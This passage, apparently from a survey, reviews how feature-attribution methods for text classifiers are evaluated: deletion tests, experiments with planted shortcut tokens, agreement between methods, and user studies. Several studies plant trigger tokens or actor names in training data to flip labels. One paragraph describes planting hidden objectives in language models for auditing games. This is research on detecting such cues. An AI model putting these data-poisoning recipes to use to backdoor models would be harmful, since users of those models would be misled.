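In the detailed results for short film reviews, the methods beat random scores only when the target was above about one half. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the model needs that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. They acknowledge that a text with zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural text, so their correction does not solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

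### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes a stricter demand. It defines an attribution as faithful only with respect to a stated set of changes to the model's input or internal state, and sets two conditions. *Agreement* requires the scores to predict the effect of each change. If $\Delta$ is the observed change in the output's logit and $\hat\Delta$ is the change that the scores imply,

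$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

must hold for a chosen tolerance $\xi$. *Validity* requires that the model's training covered such changes.

The running example shows why the set of changes matters. The table compares each method's implied effect with the real one, using the probability of the positive class instead of a logit.

| Words removed | Real effect | Leave-one-out | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
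| "not" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| "good" | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| both | 0.40 | 1.10 | 0.40 |

Leave-one-out scores match the effect of deleting each word alone, while Shapley values add up to the effect of deleting both. No pair of scores could come within 0.23 of all three effects, because the effect of deleting both words is not the sum of the effects of deleting each one. Anyone who claims that a method is faithful therefore needs to specify which deletions the claim covers.

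The validity condition rules out most deletion tests on existing chatbots, because their training included no masked text. The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, meets the condition because it learned to write by filling in masked tokens. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Training a new model this way doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one. Random masking in training also produces some patterns much more often than others, and it would rarely mask every sentiment word in a review and nothing else.

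### Steering internal features

Researchers can also test scores by changing a model's internal state instead of its input. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network, to rewrite the output of one layer as a combination of 32,768 features, few of which are active at once. They trained a classifier to recognize positive and negative sentences about films from these features, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the classifier's output.

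Next, they steered GPT-2 by increasing the activity of one feature at a time and measured how this changed the difference between the model's logits for "wonderful" and "awful". If SHAP had found the features that affect GPT-2's output, those with high scores should have had large effects, and the signs of the scores and effects should have matched.

The comparison covered 116 features, with SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 sentences. The size of the scores correlated only weakly with the size of the steering effects, at 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. With signs included, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, and neither was significantly different from zero. The linear classifier's own weights predicted the direction of the effects much better, at 0.41. For the neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a form of gradient times input correlated with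 one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but this agreement did not mean that they predicted the steering effects well.

Averaging over sentences was part of the problem. In a separate test that switched off features active in a given sentence, SHAP scores for that sentence predicted direction better than the averaged scores did, but the correlations were only 0.14 and 0.09.

However, SHAP was explaining the classifier, whereas the steering test measured GPT-2. A feature could help the classifier recognize a negative sentence without affecting which word GPT-2 produces next, and a high SHAP score for that feature would then be correct. The study is good evidence against using these scores to choose features for steering, but weaker evidence that SHAP misdescribes the classifier.

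Xie and Al-Moubayed also made known edits to sentences and checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activity each edit had changed, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. SHAP scored 0.79 when they added a clause expressing sentiment, but only 0.52 when they deleted the sentence's one sentiment word. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and they warn against concluding from a failed removal test that no feature carries the effect.

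### Interpreting a deletion result

Deletion tests are most useful for rejecting explanations. For the classifier that labels every review containing "film" as negative, removing "not good" from "The film is not good" would not change the predicted label, but removing "film" would reverse it. The test would therefore reject "not good" as the explanation, even though most readers find it convincing, and nobody would need to know about the shortcut beforehand. Similarly, if a method does no better than random scores on a particular model and task, users have little reason to rely on it there.

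A high score is evidence only that the named words affect the output when they are removed in a particular way. Two classifiers that reach the same outputs by different reasoning would receive the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. The test also can't reliably show which of two methods is better when both beat random scores, since two studies of the same dataset ranked LIME and the gradient in opposite orders. To find out which method identifies the right words, researchers need a model whose reasons they already know. They can build one by planting a shortcut in its training data, but such experiments have also produced conflicting results.

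## Experiments in which the right answer is planted

Researchers plant a shortcut by adding an artificial word to some of the training texts and setting those texts' labels to match it. If tests then show that the trained model relies on the word, a faithful explanation should rank it first. Sarpong and Commey value this design because, unlike words marked by people, it gives a controlled standard for what the model relied on. However, when two studies planted single words in the same short film reviews, plain gradients from BERT ranked the planted word first in 12% of texts in one study and 99% in the other.

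### Three kinds of planted shortcut

The 99% comes from Bastings and colleagues. They used three datasets: film reviews of about 20 tokens, film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. They trained BERT and an LSTM on the original texts plus altered copies, which made each dataset 20% larger. The altered copies contained special tokens, such as "#0" and "#1", that never occurred in the original texts, and these tokens alone determined the label. If "#1" stands for positive, "The film #1 is not good" is labeled positive.

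The shortcuts came in three kinds:

- *Single token*: "#0" gives one label and "#1" gives the other.
- *Token in context*: "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a third special token is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: both "#0" and "#1" are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the second and third kinds, Bastings and colleagues also put one special token by itself into some of the original texts without changing the label, so a model had to learn the combination.

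They then checked that the models really used the shortcuts. On new texts in which only the shortcut predicted the label, the models averaged more than 99.9% accuracy, and the worst reached 99.7%. Models trained only on the original data got 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts helped predict the label. On ordinary texts, the planted shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

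Two measures compare a method's ranking with the known answer. Let $C(x)$ be the $k$ shortcut tokens in text $x$ and $T_k(x)$ the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. Precision is the average over all test texts of

$$\frac{|T_k(x) \cap C(x)|}{k},$$

where $k$ is 1 for single tokens and 2 for the other kinds. Mean rank is how far down the list one has to read, on average, to find every shortcut token. If a method ranks "#1" first and "#0" tenth, its precision for that text is 0.5 and its rank is 10.

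### No method was best for both models

The table shows the lowest and highest precision across the datasets. The Integrated Gradients results use logits as the target, and the LIME results use 3,000 altered texts with unknown-word tokens.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
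| Plain gradient, mean | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.70–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.88 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

With BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient was nearly perfect, while the mean of the same gradient failed more often than not. On long film reviews with single tokens and the logit as the target, the gradient mean ranked the token first in 41% of texts, yet the token's average rank was 132, compared with 120 for random scores with the LSTM. The gradient mean must therefore have ranked the token near the bottom in many other texts. This suggests that the token usually had an extreme score, but that the sign of the score did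 not reliably show whether the token supported the prediction.

Gradient times input was perfect for single tokens with the LSTM and poor with BERT. Even with the LSTM, it fell to 0.35 for tokens in context on long reviews, so a method that finds the simplest shortcut can fail on a slightly harder one. The L2 norm came first with BERT, but with the LSTM it typically found only one of the two tokens. Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because of its residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged. Their result for BERT agrees with the deletion tests of Atanasova and colleagues, in which an L2 norm also came first, but in those tests it did well with LSTMs too.

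The comparison is somewhat unfair to methods with signed scores. Bastings and colleagues ranked tokens by how strongly they supported the prediction, so a token with a large negative score comes last and counts as missed. A developer looking at colored highlights would still notice it. The L2 norm is not penalized this way because it is never negative.

### Settings that change the result

On BERT, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, whether it used 100 points or 1,000. This is probably because BERT normalizes each embedding before its first layer, which undoes any shrinking toward zero. The model then receives nearly the same input at every point on the path, so extra points add no information.

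Other baselines gave different results. For single tokens in short reviews, precision was 0.29 with zeros, 0.71 with mask tokens and 0.79 with padding. But for ordered pairs in the same reviews, precision with padding was only 0.14. Precision also depended on the target. For single tokens in Wikipedia comments, the mask baseline scored 0.70 with logits and 0.28 with probabilities.

LIME's precision depended on the number of altered texts. For single tokens in Wikipedia comments, its precision with BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 altered texts to 0.98 with 1,000 and 1.00 with 3,000. Precision also depended on how words were removed. With 3,000 altered texts, LIME's precision for tokens in context in short reviews was 0.88 when unknown-word tokens replaced the words, 0.62 when mask tokens did, and 0.63 when the words were deleted. Bastings and colleagues point out that BERT's training on these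 tasks included unknown-word tokens but no mask tokens.

Precision can also hide serious failures. For tokens in context in long reviews, LIME's precision with BERT was a respectable 0.77, but its mean rank was 97, compared with 2 for the L2 norm. LIME evidently ranked the tokens it missed so low that no developer would read that far.

### Why another study reported 12%

In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) added a word to 30% of the training reviews, "dragon" if the review was positive and "lizard" if it was negative. They then checked how often each explanation method gave one of these words the highest score. The plain gradient did so in 12.1% of cases and Integrated Gradients in 13.5%. One version of their own method reached 99%. It finds the training examples that most resemble the text in the model's internal representation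 and looks for words that set them apart.

These figures may understate how well word scores can find shortcuts, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues reduced each gradient to a score by taking the mean. Bastings and colleagues blame that choice for the result, but it is probably only part of the reason, because the mean scored 0.41 to 0.43 in their own test on the same dataset.

The shortcuts also differed. "Dragon" appeared only in reviews that were already positive, so the model could often predict the right label without it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report no separate test of whether the model relied on the planted words, so a low score for "dragon" in a review that also contained "wonderful" might have been correct.

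### Corrupting the labels

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, force the model to use the planted cue. With two classes, they keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add a cue that matches the new label. A model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the new label is independent of the original text, so a model with 97% accuracy must be using the cue.

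One experiment tested attention weights on beer reviews with random labels by changing every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, but the articles received only 8.6% of its attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

In a harder version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. Over 11 training runs, the share of attention on those articles averaged 16%, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. One model put almost all its attention on them, and that result alone would have made attention look successful. All the results Bastings and colleagues report come from a single run of each model, so their exact numbers could also change with retraining.

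Classifiers that select a passage first did much better. When every article was informative, nearly all of these models selected articles almost perfectly. When only half of the articles were informative, the models also selected some uninformative ones, especially if they were trained by sampling passages at random, as in Lei and colleagues' method. Those extra words would mislead a reader, who couldn't tell them from the words that mattered.

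A model can also treat the absence of a cue as evidence. If only positive reviews contain "#1", a model may classify a text as negative because "#1" is missing, which leaves an explanation method no word to highlight. Zhou and colleagues found that attribution methods for image classifiers often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Xie and Al-Moubayed found a similar gap between added and deleted sentiment words when they scored GPT-2's internal features.

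### Networks built by hand

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four small LSTMs by hand, because there is always some doubt about how a trained model reaches its answers. The networks solved three artificial tasks without error: checking whether a string has more *a*s than *b*s, predicting the next closing bracket, and detecting certain pairs of letters in order, such as an *a* anywhere before a *b*.

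One network solved the letter-pair task by keeping counters of the letters and pairs it had read. Another solved it by imitating a finite-state automaton, a machine that switches between a fixed set of states as it reads. For "aacb", Hao expected high scores for both *a*s and the *b*. With the automaton network, the plain gradient, gradient times input and LRP all scored only the last letter.

Hao also removed the highest-scored letters one at a time until no target pair was left. With Integrated Gradients, this meant removing 47.5% of the string on average for the counter network, close to the best possible 42.7%. For the automaton network it meant removing 94.9%, hardly better than the 96.1% for random removal. Since the two networks always give the same answers, a developer could not tell from their behavior which one was in use or whether to trust the scores.

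Some of the failures depend on what Hao expected. With the counter network, leave-one-out scored both *a*s in "aacb" zero, as it does whenever two features duplicate each other. Hao also summed the signed entries of the plain gradient. In the letter-counting network these entries are equal and opposite, so every letter scored zero, whereas the L2 norm would have been positive. Gradients failed more fundamentally on the bracket network, whose units were so saturated that all three gradient methods returned only zeros. Only LRP consistently highlighted the matching bracket.

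### Shortcuts that nobody knows to look for

A developer who suspects a shortcut can test it directly by editing the text. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in which the developer suspects nothing. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time. The normal models used for comparison could switch at most 10% of the time.

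They compared maps of pixel scores on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For the plain gradient and the tag on hand X-rays, the results were:

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag, image with the tag: scores against the tag's true location | 0.65 |
| Both models, images without the tag: one model's scores against the other's | 0.37 |
| Normal model, image with the tag: scores against the tag's true location | 0.56 |

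The last row shows a false alarm, where the scores pointed to the tag almost as strongly in a model that didn't use it. Bastings and colleagues didn't check for false alarms, because all the models they explained relied on the shortcut. A method that gives high scores to any unusual token could therefore have done well in their test.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown shortcut. The evidence for this is less direct, since they describe similarities of 0.2 to 0.4 between the two models' maps as weak, so the maps did differ. But a developer normally has only one model and can't make this comparison. The problem is clearer in text, where word scores can't highlight "#1" in a review that doesn't contain it.

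They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Participants who had not heard about possible shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any type of explanation. Among those who had heard about them, only people using a method that scores named concepts, such as stripes, rejected the models. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some types of explanation may be effective on unknown shortcuts, and proposes a test that can compare all types on them.

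### Weaker cues and generative models

The special tokens in the study by Bastings and colleagues were unusually strong cues because they were always right and appeared in about a sixth of the training texts. Natural shortcuts are less clear-cut. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues deleted ratings such as "7/10" from film reviews, BERT's prediction changed in only 9% of reviews, compared with 34% when they reversed the ratings. The model evidently used the rating together with other words, so nobody knows the correct ranking of the words.

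Some shortcuts are relations between sentences rather than particular words. A model may predict that one sentence implies another because they share most of their words, as in "The banker is in a tall building" and "The banker is tall". Highlighting every word of the second sentence would be accurate, but it would not show a developer that the model relied on the overlap.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested a rarer and more natural cue on GPT-2, a generative model that they trained to label film reviews. They put one actor's name in some positive reviews and another's in some negative ones, changing only 72 of about 25,000 training texts. This lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54% when they contained the "negative" actor. When the names were in 1% of the training texts, the model mislabelled every review containing the actor tied to the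 opposite label.

Eshuijs and colleagues then checked whether scores could separate the planted name from random names in 1,000 positive reviews. This partly guards against false alarms, because a method that highlights every name would fail. LIME did better than Integrated Gradients and about as well as their own method, which traces the output of influential attention heads back to the words. Their method separated the average scores more widely and needed one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000. They tested only actors' names, so the result may not hold for other shortcuts.

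GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and here it only chose between two labels. A planted test for longer answers would also have to specify which text receives scores. Nguyen argues that no single standard can work for all attributions in generative models.

Researchers now also plant whole behaviors in language models, such as a hidden objective or a secret word, and measure whether a tool helps an AI investigator uncover them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses such "auditing games" but warns that success may not carry over to behavior that arises naturally. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted the same behaviors at equal strength using different training methods. A tool that describes a model's internal state in words revealed them much better after some training methods than after others. That tool does not score words, but word scores could be equally sensitive to how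 a shortcut got into the model.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it on a real model, by training similar models on known cues and checking that the method highlights them. Given these results, a developer should plant several kinds of cue, train more than once, and include models that ignore the cue.

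## Measurements of agreement between methods

People who explain a model in everyday use have no planted word to check the scores against, so they commonly run several methods on the same prediction and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists from technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two of them almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often run into explanations that disagreed.

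Almost all of the interviewees (24) said that scores are not comparable across methods, since LIME returns regression coefficients and SHAP returns shares of the output. Instead, they looked at whether two explanations had the same top features (21 people), gave those features the same signs (19), ranked them in the same order (18), and agreed on the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score (16). One interviewee described two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed on whether a past bankruptcy counted toward the refusal or against it.

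### Six measures and a five-word example

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. To see how they differ, suppose that two methods give these invented scores for the negative class:

| | The | film | is | not | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Method B | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.03 | +0.30 | +0.50 |

Ignoring signs, method A's order is "not", "good", "film", "The", "is", and method B's is "good", "not", "is", "The", "film". Four of the measures use only the top $k$ words. With $k = 2$, they come out as follows:

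- *Feature agreement* is the share of the top words that both lists contain. Both contain "not" and "good", so it is 1.
- *Rank agreement* counts only shared words in the same position, so it is 0.
- *Sign agreement* counts only shared words with the same sign. "Good" has opposite signs, so it is 0.5.
- *Signed rank agreement* requires the same position and the same sign, so it is 0.

The other two compare the order of all the words, or of a set that the user picks. *Pairwise rank agreement* is the share of word pairs that both lists put in the same order, which here is six out of ten. *Rank correlation* is Spearman's coefficient. With $d_i$ for the difference between word $i$'s two positions and $n$ for the number of words,

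$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{60}{120} = 0.5 .$$

Kendall's τ, the measure used in the dispute over attention, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite order. For these lists it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

The two methods therefore agree perfectly, partly or not at all, depending on the measure. Three of the four reversed pairs involve only "The", "film" and "is", whose scores are close to zero. A long text has many such pairs, so a correlation over all words can mostly reflect how the methods rank words that neither treats as important.

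Measured agreement also depends on $k$. In the example, feature agreement is 0, 1, 0.67, 0.75 and 1 as $k$ goes from 1 to 5. The last value would be 1 for any two lists, because both then contain every feature. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) therefore lets $k$ vary from sentence to sentence, and reports that this increases agreement between methods on e-SNLI.

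### Results for text, tables and images

Krishna and colleagues measured agreement among LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. For text, they trained an LSTM to sort sentences from news articles into four topics and explained its predictions on 7,600 test sentences. They set $k$ to 11, a quarter of the average sentence length.

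Rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Two random orders of 44 words would have an average rank agreement of about 0.02, so even 0.1 would be better than chance. Feature agreement was higher, especially among gradient methods. It reached 0.61 between the gradient and gradient-times-input methods, compared with 0.25 for random orders. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were about 0.2 to 0.4.

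The tabular data were COMPAS court records, with seven features per defendant, and German credit records, with 20 features per applicant. The methods disagreed more on the credit records than on the court records, and most on text. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features. Some of this increase would occur even if the methods ranked features at random, because the expected rank agreement between random orders falls from 1/7 to 1/20 to 1/44 as the number of features grows.

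On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. They disagreed because the first pair measures only sensitivity, while the second pair also depends on the feature's value.

For images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Larger features may make agreement easier, but the difference could also come from the methods, since each comparison used a different pair.

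### Lower agreement on a transformer

*Order in the Court*, a 2021 study by Neely and colleagues, compared an LSTM with DistilBERT. It covered two sets of film reviews and three tasks on pairs of sentences, with 500 test texts from each. The methods were attention weights, LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two fast approximations of Shapley values, Grad-SHAP (which builds on Integrated Gradients) and Deep-SHAP (which builds on DeepLIFT). The table shows the average Kendall's τ for some pairs of methods.

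| Methods compared | LSTM, short film reviews | LSTM, sentence pairs (SNLI) | DistilBERT, short film reviews | DistilBERT, sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
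| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The average Kendall's τ was 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding attention and pairs in which one method builds on the other. A τ of 0.11 means that two methods order about 55% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% for random orders. Attention's agreement with the other methods was 0.18 on the LSTM and 0.17 on DistilBERT.

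Perfect agreement would be too high a standard, because a single method can disagree with itself. Caraker and colleagues added small random changes to a model's weights and ranked the words of ten sentences by attention. Across ten altered copies, the rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.64. (Spearman values usually run higher than Kendall values for the same lists, as they do in the five-word example.)

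### Measurements on large language models

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT classify 100 sentences from film reviews and score the importance of each word. They compared these scores with those from LIME and leave-one-out. The three sets of scores disagreed strongly with one another but did about equally well in deletion tests. On one of these tests, comprehensiveness, leave-one-out scored 0.15, LIME 0.17 and ChatGPT's own scores 0.19 when ChatGPT scored the words before classifying the sentence.

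Huang and colleagues suggest that either the tests do not separate good explanations from bad ones, or all three methods are mediocre. Their data give some support to the first possibility. One test compares a method's ranking with the effect of deleting each word, so leave-one-out should score highest by definition, but it scored 0.00. The researchers had only the confidence that ChatGPT wrote as a decimal, and deleting one word seldom changed it. ChatGPT's word scores were also coarse, averaging 2.7 different values for 18 words. Tied words are ordered arbitrarily, which lowers any measure based on ranks.

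*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* compares LIME with Integrated Gradients on Llama models that answered multiple-choice questions and wrote five explanations for each answer. Each method scored the words of the prompt, once for the answer and once for each explanation, and ranked the explanations by how closely their scores matched the answer's. Over 10,880 questions, the two methods ranked the same explanation first about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Random rankings of five items would produce the same figures, though the paper calls this moderate agreement.

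In a more recent comparison, *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) applied Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and attention to DistilBERT and judged Integrated Gradients the most reliable after inspecting the highlighted words. The paper reports no agreement or faithfulness scores. It also counts an explanation as faithful if its words "plausibly influence" the prediction, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The study therefore cannot show which method is better and adds little to earlier comparisons.

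### Whether disagreement means that a method is wrong

Jain and Wallace treated low agreement between attention weights and other methods as evidence against attention weights, and later papers presented higher agreement as evidence that their own versions of attention were more faithful. *Order in the Court* rejects this test because it assumes there is one ideal ranking of words that every good method should approach. A ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, and several rankings may capture it equally well. For example, if two words together make one sentence contradict another, there may be no correct answer about which word matters more.

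Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, add that explanations can look similar even when their correlation is low. In one film review, almost every method highlighted the word "technically" and the colored maps looked much alike, but the average τ was 0.01. They also argue that if established methods do not agree with one another, nobody can expect attention to agree with them. This is a fair objection to using those methods as a standard, but it does not show that the methods are good, since they would also agree poorly if most of them were bad.

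The significance of a disagreement depends on whether the methods are meant to calculate the same thing. Leave-one-out and Shapley values are meant to calculate different things, so their opposite signs for "good" were not an error. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider the question of which of two conflicting methods is correct to be usually ill-posed. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in how methods measure effects, and less to differences in their quality.

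Nguyen extends this argument to generative models, where some methods that seem to compete explain different targets or score different parts of the text. In Nguyen's own test, switching the target from a token's logit to its probability changed how the words were ranked. The logit version still beat random rankings on 91% of the tokens in a deletion test, so the disagreement doesn't show that the logit version failed.

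The defense does not work for methods that share a definition. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, and here they explained the same outputs with the same padding baseline. On DistilBERT, their τ ranged from 0.04 to 0.18 across the five datasets. *Order in the Court* concludes only that the two are not interchangeable, but it seems justified to conclude that at least one of them approximates Shapley values badly on this model, unless they differ mostly in how they rank words with scores near zero.

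### Whether agreement means that the methods are right

Methods can also agree because they share a flaw. In the planted-shortcut tests on BERT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline were equally precise, but both often missed the planted word. *Order in the Court* cites a finding by Camburu and colleagues that LIME and SHAP tend to rank a token that contributes nothing as the most relevant.

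Researchers still treat agreement as a sign of quality. *CALM* (2026), which presents a language model designed to take account of culture, compares SHAP and LIME scores on 1,000 texts. It reports an average correlation of 0.64 and concludes that the model's explanations are coherent and do not depend on the method. But SHAP and LIME both score words by removing them, so unfamiliar altered texts could mislead both in the same way. Agreement between a gradient method and a removal method would be somewhat better evidence, since they share fewer weaknesses.

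Developers can also train a model so that explanation methods agree on it. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, did this by adding a penalty for differences between two methods' scores. High agreement on such a model shows that the training worked, but a separate test is needed to determine whether the scores are faithful.

### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

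Krishna and colleagues also ran an online study with 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions on the court records. In 68% of their answers, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers chose the pairs to cover different levels of agreement, so the 68% figure does not estimate how often methods conflict in practice.

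When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7% of the time. Their main reasons were that they considered one method better in general (33% of cases), for example because of its theory or because the paper was newer, that one explanation fitted their intuition better (32%), and that LIME or SHAP suited tabular data (23%). None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Choosing by intuition also favors plausibility over faithfulness.

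Of the 19 participants who answered questions about their own work, 14 had encountered such disagreements. Seven of the 14 followed personal rules, such as using a favorite method or the one with the best documentation, and five described no way of resolving the disagreements. These 12 make up the 86% that the paper highlights. The other two proposed measuring how faithful each explanation was.

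## Studies with human users

Practitioners mostly choose between conflicting explanations by habit or intuition, so their preferences don't show whether the explanations help them. Researchers have tested this directly in two ways. In a simulatability test, people study a model's explanations and then predict its outputs. In a decision study, people do a task with a model's advice, and researchers compare those who see explanations with those who see only the model's answer and sometimes its confidence. The two tests measure different things, because a person may learn to predict a model without getting better at the task, and an explanation may help with the task without revealing how the model works.

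### Predicting what a model will do

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example in which a model answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A user would then expect the model to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the user about the model.

Two flaws can make a test of how well people predict a model's output meaningless. LIME's output includes the model's predicted probability, so showing a LIME explanation of the test input reveals the answer. And if the model is usually right, people can predict its output by doing the task themselves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. In their main test, they never explained the inputs whose outputs people had to predict. They also chose inputs so that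 the model was wrong on half of them, so someone who always gave the true label would score only 50%.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified sentences from film reviews, and another used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The study covered LIME, Anchors and three other kinds of explanation. A prototype model classifies each input by its closest match among learned examples and shows that example. The decision boundary method shows a series of edits to the input that reverses the prediction. A composite method combined the other four.

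The *forward* test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 inputs with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the first 16 inputs again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the *counterfactual* test, participants saw an input, its true label and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input. They then repeated this with an explanation of the original prediction. The edits changed the model's prediction half the time.

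The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, once people had explanations. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Method | Film reviews | Census data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
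| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. No method reliably helped people predict the text classifier's output. Even the significant results are tentative, because about one in 20 comparisons would pass the usual threshold by chance if no method had any effect. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of five points.

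Written explanations have done little better. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. Accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanation and 63.4% with it, a difference of about 15 answers in 700, which could be due to chance. Participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations made predictions worse. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred from this how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

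### Models in place of people

People can study only a few dozen examples, so Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, replaced them with a second model. This student learns to imitate the explained model, the teacher, from its outputs on training texts. The value of an explanation method is the improvement in the student's accuracy when the training texts come with explanations:

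$$\Pr[S_{\text{with}}(x) = f(x)] - \Pr[S_{\text{without}}(x) = f(x)] ,$$

where $f$ is the teacher, $S$ is the student and $x$ is a new text. Neither student receives explanations for the new texts, so an explanation can't simply encode the answer.

The teacher was a BERT classifier of film reviews, and each explanation consisted of 10% of a review's tokens. Some student models learned to focus their attention on these tokens, and others learned to predict the tokens along with the label. The table gives the accuracy of a BERT student that used the first approach and an LSTM student that used the second. The last column gives each explanation method's comprehensiveness on the teacher.

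| Explanation | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | LSTM student, 8,000 reviews | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 85.1% | – |
| Random tokens | 90.6% | 86.4% | 0.04 |
| LIME | 91.3% | 87.1% | 0.32 |
| Plain gradient, norm | 91.6% | 86.9% | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6% | 87.3% | 0.17 |
| Attention weights | 93.9% | 88.3% | 0.28 |

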